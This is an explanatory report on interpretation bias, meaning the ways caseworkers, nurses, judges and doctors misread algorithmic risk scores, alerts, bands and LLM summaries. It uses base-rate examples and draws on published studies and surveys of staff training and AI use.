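# Interpretation bias among public officials and health workers who use algorithmic tools without training

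## What interpretation bias is and whom it affects

Interpretation bias is a systematic error that arises when people misunderstand what an algorithm's output means or how the algorithm works. The term comes from research on bias in artificial intelligence (AI). The bias matters in public agencies and health services, where officials and health workers increasingly decide individual cases using software they haven't been trained to understand.

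Two invented examples show how users can read too much or too little into a score even when the software works as designed. A caseworker in a benefits office sees a 7 beside a claimant's name, and a nurse in a hospital sees a 7 beside a patient's. Their only training was a colleague showing them which button brings up the score. The caseworker concludes that the claimant is probably committing fraud and stops the payment. In fact, the software ranks claims by their resemblance to past overpayments, many of which were the office's own mistakes, and a 7 puts this claim only slightly above the middle of the ranking. The nurse, who used a 20-point scale at another hospital, takes the 7 as mild and moves on to the next patient. On this ward the scale stops at 10, and its designers intended a 7 as a prompt to call a doctor.

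### The tools and the people who use them

An algorithmic decision tool is software that gives a person a score, flag, ranking, recommendation or text to use in deciding a case. Some of these tools use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from records of past cases. Others apply a formula that a clerk could work out by hand. The newest kind is the large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text in answer to written requests. A tool's output is whatever it shows the user, and interpretation bias arises between that output and what the user concludes from it.

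| Kind of output | What appears on the screen | An example of a user |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | A number or band for how likely some event is | A call screener in child welfare, deciding whether to send an investigator |
| Alert | A warning, once a score or measurement crosses a threshold | A nurse on a ward where software watches for deteriorating patients |
| Ranking | A list of cases in order of priority | A benefits official choosing which claims to check |
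| Recommendation | A proposed action or diagnosis | A doctor reading a scan |
| LLM text | A summary, an answer or a draft letter | A social worker facing a long case file |

The people in the right-hand column are frontline workers who decide individual cases. Most of them are skilled at this work, but their expertise is not in statistics. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that physicians bring medical expertise to an AI system, not expertise in data modelling. Such experts rarely help design the system and do not necessarily have the training to govern its use, yet current legal and governance arrangements rely on them to catch its mistakes.

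*Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024), which draws on public-sector use cases, describes a similar gap. Several participants reported trouble with interpreting a system's limitations and uncertainty. The difficulty affected both policy-makers and end users, who sometimes lacked contact with the developers who could have explained. These are participants' opinions, not results from a test of understanding. One participant wanted training that would remind users not to rely on the tool, because the decision is theirs. That reminder might have helped the caseworker with the 7, but it would not have helped the nurse, who needed to take the number more seriously.

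The consequences mostly fall on people other than the staff who use the tool, such as the claimant whose payment stops or the patient whom no doctor comes to see. The deployer, meaning the hospital or agency that puts the tool to use, chooses it and decides how much to explain to staff.

### Two definitions

Two definitions of interpretation bias are in use, and they describe different faults. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) gives the older one. The paper uses "bias" to mean deviation from a standard, without implying prejudice, and lists interpretation bias as the last of five sources of bias. It occurs when a user, or a larger automated system, misinterprets an algorithm's outputs or functioning. The underlying problem is a mismatch between the information the algorithm produces and the information its user needs, which can occur "even within the intended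 context of operation".

In their practical example, one part of an automated monitoring system assigns each person a "surveillance value", and another part uses those values, without a human reading them, to decide whom to track. The value could be the system's uncertainty about the person's identity, the probability that the person is now doing something worth watching, or the person's similarity to known offenders in a database. Each meaning calls for a different response, so if the second part assumes the wrong one, it will track the wrong people even if the values are accurate. The caseworker with the 7 made much the same mistake by treating a measure of resemblance as a probability of guilt.

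Danks and London's other example concerns regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with several inputs and gives each input a coefficient. An input gets a nonzero coefficient if it is associated with the outcome after the method has allowed for the other inputs, even if the input is an effect of the outcome. A program that predicts who has influenza might well give weight to purchases of cough medicine, but that wouldn't mean cough medicine causes influenza. Danks and London note that reading coefficients as causal strength is nevertheless common in some sciences.

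Interpretation bias also occurs in care services. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) reports on fieldwork with an English social welfare organisation that was introducing a machine learning tool to prevent falls among older people. Those involved tried to use feature importance, which measures how much each input contributes to a prediction, to work out which services a person should receive. They then found that services could not change those features. The researchers interviewed data scientists, project managers, consultants and service administrators there, which suggests that the mistake is not limited to untrained frontline staff.

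Reinmund and colleagues also describe something very close to Danks and London's mismatch, which they call "mismatched objectives". A child welfare worker may want to know whether a child is in danger now, while the tool predicts whether there will be a new referral in the longer term. Even a perfectly accurate score would then not measure the child's current danger.

The second definition is NIST's. The glossary in Schwartz and colleagues defines interpretation bias as a distortion in how people process information, in which they read the algorithm's output "according to their internalized biases and views". The wording is unchanged from the draft, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Down and colleagues, 2021), after about nine months of public comment and revision. Both glossaries cite *Algorithms, Platforms, and Ethnic Bias*, a short 2019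 viewpoint by Silva and Kenney in Communications of the ACM. Its example is an unconsciously biased judge who receives a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending and uses it as a "scientific" justification for a biased decision.

The meaning of interpretation bias shifted as Silva and Kenney extended Danks and London's scheme. In a longer, earlier version, Silva and Kenney (2018) still tied the problem to the output itself. They argued that a prediction is only a risk that something will happen and the output is ambiguous, so one judge may see a score of 6 as high while another sees it as low. In their 2019 definition, they dropped the ambiguity and kept only the reader's prejudice.

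The example of the judge and the score of 6 also shows how the definitions differ. Suppose the judge bears the defendant no ill will but takes 6 out of 10 to mean a 60 percent chance of a new crime, when it means that the defendant scored above about half of a comparison group. Danks and London's definition covers this error, but NIST's does so at most under a loose reading, because no internalised bias played a part. Now suppose the judge understands the score but cites it to justify a harsh decision already made out of dislike for the defendant. This fits NIST's definition but not Danks and London's, because the judge has not misread anything.

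From here on, this report uses "interpretation bias" in Danks and London's sense, restricted to human users. One reason is that a better explanation might correct a misreading, whereas Schwartz and colleagues warn that awareness of an implicit bias does not ensure control over it. Treating the two as one would make it hard to tell whether training works. Some of the NIST literature also fits this usage. Outside its glossary, the 2021 draft notes that people interpret a model's output differently and that designers who ignore those differences contribute to misinterpretation. Another NIST report from the same year, on the psychology of interpretability (NIST, 2021), describes interpretation as the ability to put a model's output in context by relating it to the purpose of the system's design and to the user's own goals. A user can therefore misinterpret an output by failing to relate it to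 either one.

Clinical psychologists use "interpretation bias" in a different sense, to mean the tendency to read ambiguous events as threatening, and a search for the phrase will mostly turn up their work. *Negative interpretation bias and emotional responses to positive contexts* gives the example of a speaker who sees a listener yawn and infers boredom, when the listener may have slept badly. This research concerns emotional disorders and does not address whether a nurse understands a risk score. Stuijfzand, Creswell and colleagues (2017), in *Is anxiety associated with negative interpretations of ambiguity in children and adolescents?*, pooled 77 studies and found a medium-sized association between anxiety and such readings.

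### Four neighbouring errors

Other biases can cause the same wrong decision in a different way. Suppose the nurse has now learned the ward's scale and knows that a 7 calls for a doctor.

Automation bias is following a tool's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, or failing to look for such evidence. *Computer Says No* (2021) uses Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 account of the term, in which a system gives incorrect advice and the human neither questions it nor seeks further information. The nurse would show automation bias by calling the emergency team for a 7 while looking at a sensor that has plainly slipped off the patient's finger. In that case, the nurse understands what the number means but fails to check whether it is right.

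The distinction between automation bias and interpretation bias is less clear in the literature than in the example. Silva and Kenney define automation bias as the belief that an output is objectively true, when it is a prediction with a confidence level. That belief is a misreading, so it is also interpretation bias by Danks and London's definition. Because of this overlap, a study that records only how often people follow wrong advice cannot show whether they misunderstood the advice or understood it and did not check it. To find out, researchers have to ask them what they thought it meant.

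In algorithm aversion, by contrast, the user rejects the output even where following it would lead to better decisions. Hatherley (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, adds that this can persist even after the user has watched the system perform well for a long time. For example, a dermatologist who knows that a program outperforms the unaided eye on skin lesions might see it make one small error and ignore it from then on. Hatherley reports that aversion is most common among users with expertise in the field, among those who have seen the system err, and where the system seems opaque. Aversion overlaps with interpretation bias when the system seems opaque, since people may dismiss an output because they cannot tell what it means.

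*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats automation bias and algorithm aversion as opposites, the first leading people to over-comply with a tool and the second to under-comply. Interpretation bias can lead to either error. It made the caseworker act on a weak signal and the nurse pass over a strong one. The goal in both cases is appropriate reliance, following the tool when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong.

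Selective adherence depends on who the case is about. Schwartz and colleagues, citing Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, define it as an inclination to adopt algorithmic advice when it matches one's existing beliefs and stereotypes. For example, a benefits official might read every fraud flag correctly but act on the flags against foreign-born claimants and find grounds to override the tool's recommendation when the claimant was born locally. The judge who used a score to justify a decision made out of dislike is another example.

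Transfer context bias comes from using a tool on people, places or tasks it wasn't built for. Danks and London describe a healthcare algorithm that moves from a research hospital to a rural clinic. The patients differ, so the predictions go wrong. If the algorithm was designed for the hospital's level of resources, its advice on allocating care may also be unjust. A nurse at the clinic could know the manual thoroughly and still be misled, because the algorithm's output is unreliable there.

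*Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2021), an article published by Technology and Society, groups interpretation bias and transfer context bias under "bias in usage". The grouping is reasonable because both arise once the tool is in use, but the remedies differ. Explaining the output better may correct a misreading, but it will not make a hospital's model fit a village. For that, someone must test the tool again on local patients, adjust it or stop using it. Some cases involve both biases. Employers who screen applicants by credit score, Silva and Kenney's example of transfer context bias, use the score in a new setting and also assume it measures something it does not.

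### Is it just user error?

A sceptic may object that interpretation bias is just human error. Zhai and Krajcik (2022) make a version of this argument in *Pseudo AI Bias*. They argue that many supposed biases of AI result from people's misunderstanding, misoperation or excessive expectations, and that blaming the AI spreads needless fear. One of their examples is a widely used commercial program in the United States that gave patients risk scores based on past medical spending. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Spending reflects what people can afford as well as how ill they are. Zhai and Krajcik blame the doctors who took the score for a measure of illness.

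Danks and London grant that one might call interpretation bias user error, but they reply that the situation is often more complex, because developers are "rarely able to fully specify the exact semantic content" of their algorithms in every context. If the developer has not settled what an output means, the user has no correct reading to rely on. A doctor who sees the word "risk" beside a number cannot deduce that it refers to the risk of high spending, so someone has to tell them.

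The medical example supports Danks and London better than it supports the sceptic. Zhai and Krajcik themselves report that Obermeyer and colleagues, who studied the program, traced the problem to the choice of label, the quantity the program learned to predict, and showed that a different label reduced the disparity. A doctor using the program could not have made that change. Programmers do not always choose the label alone, either. Reinmund and colleagues find that mismatched objectives often begin when an organisation fixes the prediction target early, based on managerial priorities such as long-term savings rather than the decisions frontline staff have to make.

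The objection is partly right. "User error" is a fair description when a maker states plainly what a score means, the deployer passes the statement on, and a caseworker ignores it. It is also fair for a slip, such as reading 17 for 71. Unlike a slip, interpretation bias is systematic. When most of a night shift misreads the same scale in the same way, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the label on the screen or training that covered only how to operate the tool. Zhai and Krajcik themselves recommend guidance tailored to users and certification for the people who operate AI applications. Someone other than the user has to write that guidance, and they must first establish what the output means.

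## How scores, alerts and generated text are misread

Suppose a manual gives an alert a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. This means the alert goes off for 80 percent of people who have the condition it looks for, such as an illness or an overpaid claim, and stays off for 90 percent of people who don't. A nurse or caseworker looking at an alert needs a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases in which the condition is present. Users who mistake the 80 percent for that figure will treat or investigate many people who don't have the condition.

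### Sensitivity read as the chance that this person has the condition

Suppose an agency uses a tool with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity to screen 10,000 people, of whom 200 (2 percent) have the condition. The tool flags 160 of those 200, but it also flags 980 of the 9,800 people who do not have the condition. Only 160 of the 1,140 alerts are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 14 percent. A worker who takes the 80 percent sensitivity as the chance that a flagged person has the condition overestimates that chance almost sixfold.

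False alerts outnumber true ones here because so few people have the condition in the first place. That share is the base rate. With *b* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity, the formula is:

$$PPV = \frac{b \times s}{b \times s + (1-b) \times (1-c)}$$

The top line is the share of everyone the tool assessed who received a true alert, and the bottom line is the share who received any alert. The formula is a case of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The next table applies it to the same invented tool at three base rates.

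| People with the condition, per 10,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value | People with the condition but no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 990 | 7% | 20 |
| 200 (2%) | 160 | 980 | 14% | 40 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 900 | 47% | 200 |

The reliability of a positive result from a real test also depends on how common the condition is. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, cite figures from Germany's public health institute for a rapid coronavirus test with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. The share of positive results that were correct was 2 percent when 5 people in 10,000 had the virus and 82 percent when 1,000 in 10,000 had it. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence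 for intracranial bleeding detection* reports that some 40 to 50 percent of AI alerts for bleeding inside the skull are false among unselected emergency patients, and that the alerts are far more reliable in high-risk groups such as trauma patients. A nurse who moves from a trauma unit to a general emergency department should therefore trust the same alert less.

Workers can also take a 14 percent chance too lightly. Someone who learns that six alerts in seven are false may stop opening them, which is a worry with hospital sepsis alerts. Yet a flagged person in the example is seven times as likely as the average person to have the condition. Whether that justifies acting depends on the action. A 14 percent chance may well justify a phone call, but stopping someone's payments is much harder to defend.

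Skewed training data can make misreading worse. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, asked 46 laypeople to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart using two versions of a screening tool. One version was trained on data with far too many dengue cases. Participants were less able to rely on that version only when it was right, and the tool's skew and participants' neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The sample was small and not made up of professionals, but laypeople do use self-diagnosis tools.

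### How well clinicians read the figures

Medical training does not reliably prevent people from overlooking the base rate when they interpret a positive result. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care. One question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, then asked how likely a person with a positive result was to have the disease. The median answer was 95 percent, and the correct answer is 2 percent. The median answer matched the specificity, so many respondents presumably reasoned that a test with a 5 percent false positive rate must be right 95 percent of the time. This reasoning leaves out the base rate, as does the slightly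 different mistake of confusing sensitivity with predictive value.

The survey also asked about ordinary patients without giving respondents accuracy figures for the tests. For a 45-year-old woman with no risk factors and a positive mammogram, the median estimate of the chance of cancer was 50 percent, against 3 to 9 percent in the research literature. Respondents put her chance of cancer before the test at 5 percent, when the evidence supported 0.2 to 0.3 percent. Morgan and colleagues attribute most of the overestimation to such starting points. If they are right, a course that explains sensitivity and specificity but not how rare the condition is locally would leave most of the error in place. The error also affects the treatment decisions respondents say they would make. After a positive culture, 71 percent said they would prescribe antibiotics for a man with bacteria in his urine but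 no symptoms of infection.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) reports that clinicians generally overestimate the chance of disease both before and after testing. It adds that medical students may learn about test accuracy, but that training in probability as part of clinical work is lacking.

Hefter and colleagues gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems with the figures in percentages and asked how certain they were of each answer. Depending on the problem, between 57 and 93 percent of the physicians were wrong. Weighted by confidence, wrong answers outweighed right ones for 70 percent of physicians and 73 percent of students, a difference too small to be meaningful. This was true of all 11 resident physicians and about half of the 19 specialists and senior physicians. Those groups are very small, and doctors who are better at such reasoning may be more likely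 to become seniors. Confidence still matters, because someone who feels sure of a wrong reading has little reason to check it.

These studies used written problems about medical tests, and most involved no AI. The arithmetic is the same for an AI alert, but people may behave differently on a ward or in a benefits office. Direct evidence is harder to find. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that research on health professionals and AI has mostly measured whether they accept the tools, and much less whether they understand them.

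### Whether natural frequencies help

The example of 10,000 people used natural frequencies, which are counts of people in place of percentages. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes the best-known demonstration of their effect, an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer. They told 24 experienced physicians that 0.3 percent of people have colon cancer and that a test for hidden blood in the stool has a sensitivity of 50 percent and a false positive rate of 3 percent. When asked how likely someone with a positive result was to have cancer, the physicians gave answers from 1 to 99 percent. The correct answer is about 5 percent. Another 24 physicians received the same information as counts, and 16 of them answered correctly.

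Larger bodies of evidence show a smaller benefit. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which about 4 percent of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems when the information was given as percentages, and about 24 percent when it was given as natural frequencies. Even with natural frequencies, about three in four people got the wrong answer. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Staff who struggle with numbers may therefore benefit least from the change.

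Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Some think people learn from experience by counting events, so counts suit the way the mind works and also need fewer calculations. Others think counts only make it easier to see that one group is part of another, as the 160 true alerts are part of the 1,140. If so, a good diagram should also help, and there is some evidence that it does. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* cites a study in which 8 percent of estimates were correct when clinicians saw sensitivity and specificity, and 73 percent when they saw a graphic.

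Natural frequencies, which express risk as counts of people, also become harder to use when a second test result arrives. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) compared them with odds in a trial with 329 medical and psychology students. If 10 people in 1,000 carry a virus, the odds of carrying it are 10 to 990. If each positive test multiplies the odds by eight, one positive result raises them to 80 to 990 and a second raises them to 640 to 990, a chance of about 39 percent. For a single test, 36 percent of students answered correctly with natural frequencies and 22 percent with odds, and the most common error with natural frequencies was still to give the test's sensitivity as the answer. For two positive tests, only 5 percent answered correctly with natural frequencies and 11 percent with odds.

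The second multiplication is valid only if the two tests' errors are independent. Two alerts that draw on the same hospital record or benefits file will often be wrong together, so a worker who treats the second as independent confirmation will overestimate the risk even if the arithmetic is correct.

### When two workers read one alert differently

Suppose an agency's policy is to act whenever the chance exceeds 30 percent, and an alert has the positive predictive value of 14 percent from the example. A worker who reads the alert as an 80 percent chance acts, while a colleague who reads it as 14 percent does not. Both believe they are following the policy, but two people with identical files get different treatment because different workers opened them.

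This unevenness adds a problem beyond the error itself. If the whole office read the alert as 80 percent, it would act far too often, but it would treat like cases alike, and a manager who noticed could correct everyone with one instruction. When only some staff misread it, the office's total number of actions may look reasonable, and nobody may notice. The misreading can also stay hidden for years in an office where the base rate is 10 percent, because the correct reading there is 47 percent and both workers would act. The one who reads 80 percent would start making wrong decisions only after moving to an office where the condition is rarer.

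Real estimates differ at least as much as those in the invented example. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, the middle half of attending physicians' estimates of the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram ranged from 20 to 80 percent. With a threshold of 30 percent for acting, some of them would have acted on the same result and others would have waited.

### Ranks and bands read as probabilities

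Many tools show a position on a scale instead of a probability. A user who sees five risk bands may assume that they divide the range from 0 to 100 percent equally, with the top band meaning a risk above 80 percent. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 4*, part of a set of recommendations for risk assessment in criminal justice, describes a US pretrial tool in which only 35 percent of defendants in the highest of five bands missed court or were rearrested. The separate rates for missing court and for rearrest were no higher than 20 percent in any band, a level the user would expect only in the lowest. In Colorado's tool, the lowest band covers scores from 0 to 17 and the highest from 51 to 82, and about half of the people in the highest band still appeared in court. A judge who takes "highest risk" to mean near certainty may detain someone who would have appeared.

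Some scores do correspond to a probability, so it is also wrong to assume that none do. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What Is Risk Assessment* gives the example of a score of 6, which may correspond to a 60 percent risk, meaning that 60 percent of people with that score reoffended in the study that validated the tool. On another scale, 6 may only mean slightly above the middle. Users cannot tell which is the case from the number alone.

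The same confusion occurs with medical images. Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Is a score enough?*, point out that one mammography program scores images from 1 to 10 while another gives percentages, and that a software update can change the same image's score from 3 to 2. They expect radiologists to set their own cut-offs, with one recommending a biopsy at a score of 2 or higher and another at 3 or higher. They did not measure this in their commentary, but research on courts suggests they are right.

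In *What's Risk Got to Do With It* (2023), McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues had 309 judges and juvenile court and probation staff read about a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time. The researchers randomly varied the boy's risk band from low to very high. Participants estimated a greater chance of reoffending when the band was higher, and those who estimated a greater chance were more inclined to place the boy away from home. But the band had no simple, significant relationship with that decision, because participants used their own idea of what each band meant. One weakness is that the researchers excluded another 221 people who failed attention checks, including 123 who failed the one about the boy's risk level.

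Verbal labels offer no common scale either. Hilton, Carter and colleagues (2008) found that 60 forensic clinicians disagreed about what terms such as "high risk" meant, and that their ratings of one group of violent offenders shifted when they compared it with another. Numbers alone don't solve this, because people can read 40 percent correctly and still disagree about whether it is high. *Risk Perception and Risk Communication* tested 298 US judges, pretrial officers and lawyers with either a single probability or a range from 30 to 50 percent. The format made no difference to their decisions, and they interpreted the value subjectively.

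Bernstein and colleagues propose printing two local error rates beside each score. In their example, a mammogram score of 0.2 or higher would come with a note that 98 percent of images at or above that level are normal, and that 0.24 percent of those below it show cancer. They suggest an experiment to test this but have not run it. Schulz and colleagues point out that clinicians have to adjust the base rate to the individual patient, which is a difficulty for any such fixed figure, but a printed local rate would still be a better starting point than a score of 0.2 alone.

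### The prediction target read as the worker's question

A prediction target is the event a tool estimates, and its name on the screen may not show how that event is defined. McPhee and colleagues explain that, for "recidivism", some instruments and studies count rearrests, others reconvictions and others what young people themselves report. Some cover only violent or sexual offences. A probation officer who wants to know whether a boy will hurt someone may be looking at the chance that police will arrest him for any offence. Where police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, a target based on arrests will also tend to overstate how often Black youths reoffend compared with white youths.

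A score can also cover a different time span from the decision it informs. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* that call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, assess a child's present danger using a tool that predicts long-term risk. A screener who takes a low score to mean that the child is safe now could leave a child in danger, and one who takes a high score to mean an emergency could send an investigator to a family with no urgent problem. The tool's designers meant the long-term prediction to complement the screeners' own judgement, but the screeners were unsure how to combine the two.

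Kawakami and colleagues add that workers should not be graded by how well they predict the tool's target, because this assumes they should learn to decide as the tool would, when their job is to answer a different question. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, advises them to ask what a model predicted and how its makers defined the label. It warns that "predicts deterioration" is too vague to use unless someone can state what staff should do differently when they see the output.

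### Risk factors read as causes

Some tools list the factors that raised a score. These factors were associated with the event the tool predicts in past records, but they did not necessarily cause it. An untrained user may still try to lower the risk by changing them.

Imagine a benefits tool that gives higher scores to claimants who have recently changed bank accounts. A caseworker concludes that the new account caused the overpayment, asks the claimant to confirm the account details and closes the case. In fact the claimant has separated from a partner, which changed both the household's income and its bank account. The income record is still out of date, so the overpayments continue.

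Factors that lower a score can be more dangerous to misread. Suppose a hospital's tool gives lower risk scores to patients who see a heart specialist, because the specialist's care keeps them well. A doctor who takes the low score to mean that these patients don't need the specialist would end the care that keeps their risk low.

Partnership on AI recommends showing users how each input contributes to a prediction. This can help a caseworker spot that a score rests on an old address or a mistyped income. But users who haven't been trained to tell predictors from causes may read the inputs as causes. How often frontline workers make this mistake is uncertain. Danks and London called it common, but they were writing about scientists, and the fieldwork on preventing falls in England described only one project.

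### No alert read as an all-clear

In the example with a base rate of 2 percent, 8,860 people get no alert, and 40 of them have the condition. The absence of an alert is reassuring, since it lowers the chance of having the condition from 2 percent to about half a percent, but those 40 are a fifth of everyone who has it. A nurse who skips the usual checks because no alert has appeared will miss patients whose symptoms were plain at the bedside. An alert may also fail to appear because the tool lacked data, for instance because nobody had entered the patient's blood pressure.

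For the tools that detect bleeding inside the skull, the meta-analysis estimates that fewer than 2 percent of unflagged scans in a typical emergency department show a bleed. It supports giving those scans lower priority while radiologists attend to flagged and complicated ones. This is sound as long as a radiologist still reads the unflagged scans.

A tool can also be designed to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested one that shows the message "the model defers to you" instead. They gave 259 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. Without AI, the clinicians failed to give a needed treatment in 31 percent of the relevant decisions.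 When the tool deferred, they failed to give it in 42 percent, although every participant in that group had ticked a box confirming that deferral did not mean the condition was absent. The rate of unnecessary treatment was about the same as without AI.

Some clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, which would be interpretation bias. Jabbour and colleagues offer another explanation, that the diagnoses still on the screen came to mind more easily. Their data cannot show which explanation is correct. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This is consistent with clinicians learning from experience what a deferral means, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

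People can also read too little into a negative result. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, the median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 5 percent before a mammogram and still 5 percent after a negative one. After a chest X-ray that showed no pneumonia, 73 percent of respondents would still have prescribed antibiotics. Training that only warned staff against trusting negative results would make this error worse.

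### Fluent text read as checked fact

An LLM can word a mistake as smoothly as a correct statement, so the style gives the reader little help in telling them apart. Generated text also looks less like an estimate than a score does, and an untrained user may take a clear, confident sentence as a sign that someone or something has checked it. A summary is an unchecked draft until the tool or a person has compared it with the source.

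Suppose a social worker reads in a generated summary of a 300-page file that the father "completed a parenting course", when the file records only that he was referred to one. The social worker might then recommend the child's return home based on that error. Another social worker who distrusts all generated text and skims the file instead may do no better, and could miss a hospital visit on page 212 that the summary correctly mentioned. Both would do better to use the summary to find the important passages and then read those passages in the file.

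There is less evidence on how frontline workers interpret generated text than on how they interpret test results. In interviews for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians worried that AI always gives an answer, even where a doctor would remain uncertain. One radiologist said, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." These physicians were concerned about diagnostic AI in general, and they had evidently noticed the problem. Some software does abstain, as Jabbour and colleagues' experiment shows, but users then have to understand the abstention.

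A percentage in generated text can look more exact than it is. *Predictive accuracy of a general-purpose artificial intelligence model for cut-out* compared ChatGPT's predictions with the outcomes of 989 operations to fix broken hips. In a cut-out, the screw breaks through the bone. ChatGPT gave 18 patients a risk of 70 percent or more, and none of them had a cut-out. When the model was limited to yes or no, its answers were consistent with a "yes" for any risk above roughly 25 to 35 percent. A surgeon who read "30 percent" as "probably not" could therefore have received a "yes" from the same model about the same patient.

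## Surveys of training and understanding among staff

Many public servants and health workers now use AI at work, and most of those surveyed about training have had little or none. Researchers have usually asked staff to rate how well they understand what a tool shows them instead of testing them, so their actual understanding is harder to establish.

### Use among public servants

The largest set of answers comes from InnovateUS, a US initiative that has taught more than 250,000 public professionals about AI, design and data analysis, according to its researchers in Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*. *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) covers 106,300 questionnaires that the initiative collected before its courses between June 2024 and May 2026. Of the people who answered, 51 percent had never used generative AI, which produces text or images,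 and another 14 percent had tried it privately but never at work. Among the non-users, 28 percent said it did not apply to their role, 23 percent did not know how to use it, and 19 percent were unsure whether they were allowed to.

These people volunteered for a course, so the 51 percent is not an estimate for US government staff as a whole. It would be too high if beginners are more likely to sign up than colleagues who already use AI every day, and too low if the people least interested in AI stay away.

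Surveys differ widely on how many public servants use AI. ITIF (2026), a US technology policy institute, reports that over 70 percent of 3,335 public servants in ten countries use it. The research firm Public First ran that survey, with sponsorship from Google. The Hoover Institution found in late 2024 that a quarter of US civil servants used generative AI for work. AI use has probably grown since then, but the two surveys also covered different countries, and the Hoover survey asked only about generative AI.

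Averages like these hide large differences between jobs. CDO Magazine's *1 in 4 Civil Servants Use GenAI, Adoption To Surge* (2024) reports that 71 percent of higher education staff in the Hoover survey used generative AI, compared with 13 percent or fewer in the judiciary, social work and law enforcement. Gallup also finds that use often depends on the role, especially on whether it can be done remotely.

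In Scotland, the news outlet Futurescot surveyed 130 public sector staff in 2026. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that three-quarters used AI tools their organisation had approved and 52 percent did so at least weekly. Nearly all of these users had Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, and few used specialist tools. Twenty-one percent used personal, unapproved tools for work, including almost one in five of those who said their organisation's rules were clear. Respondents rated their trust in AI at 4.5 out of 10 on average, and 89 percent distrusted its tendency to make things up. This distrust may protect them from some errors, but they may still not know which outputs to doubt. The sample is small, so even if Futurescot had drawn it at random, the 52 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

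Most of these surveys don't cover the scores and flags that many frontline workers see. A call screener who gets a risk score with every referral could truthfully report never having used generative AI, so the low figure for social workers doesn't mean few of them work with algorithmic tools.

### Use among health workers

Two large surveys of general practitioners (GPs) in the UK produced similar results in 2025. In January, *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 percent of 1,005 GPs had purposely used generative AI in clinical practice, up from 20 percent in a separate sample a year earlier. The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) surveyed 2,316 of its members in July and August, and Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* reports that 28 percent of 2,108 GPs in that survey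 used AI tools of any kind.

Much of this use is for paperwork. In the RCGP survey, 57 percent of AI users had used it for notes and documentation, and 28 percent for help with clinical decisions. In Blease and colleagues' sample, 27 percent of users, or about 7 percent of all participating GPs, had asked AI for possible diagnoses.

The Nuffield Trust also found that a third of male GPs used AI, compared with a quarter of female GPs. The share was 31 percent in England, 20 percent in Scotland and 9 percent in Northern Ireland, and it was lower in deprived areas (27 percent) than in affluent ones (35 percent). About 15 percent of all GPs used tools they had found themselves, either alone or alongside tools from their practice, and a practice that is unaware of such a tool can't train its doctors to use it.

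US doctors report more use of AI than British doctors. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,183 physicians in November 2024 for *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025). It showed them a list of 15 uses, and 66 percent said they currently used at least one. By 2026 the figure was over 80 percent, and respondents had an average of 2.3 uses each. More doctors will report using AI when shown a list that includes translation and billing codes than when asked about clinical practice, so the actual gap between American and British doctors is probably smaller than the reported one.

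Physicians don't always know whether they are using AI. In the 2024 survey, 32 percent were certain that they used clinical AI tools and 26 percent were certain that they did not. The other 41 percent were not certain either way. Software makers often build a prediction into a patient record, where it may look like any other number. A doctor who doesn't realise that a number is a prediction has little reason to ask what it predicts or how often it is wrong.

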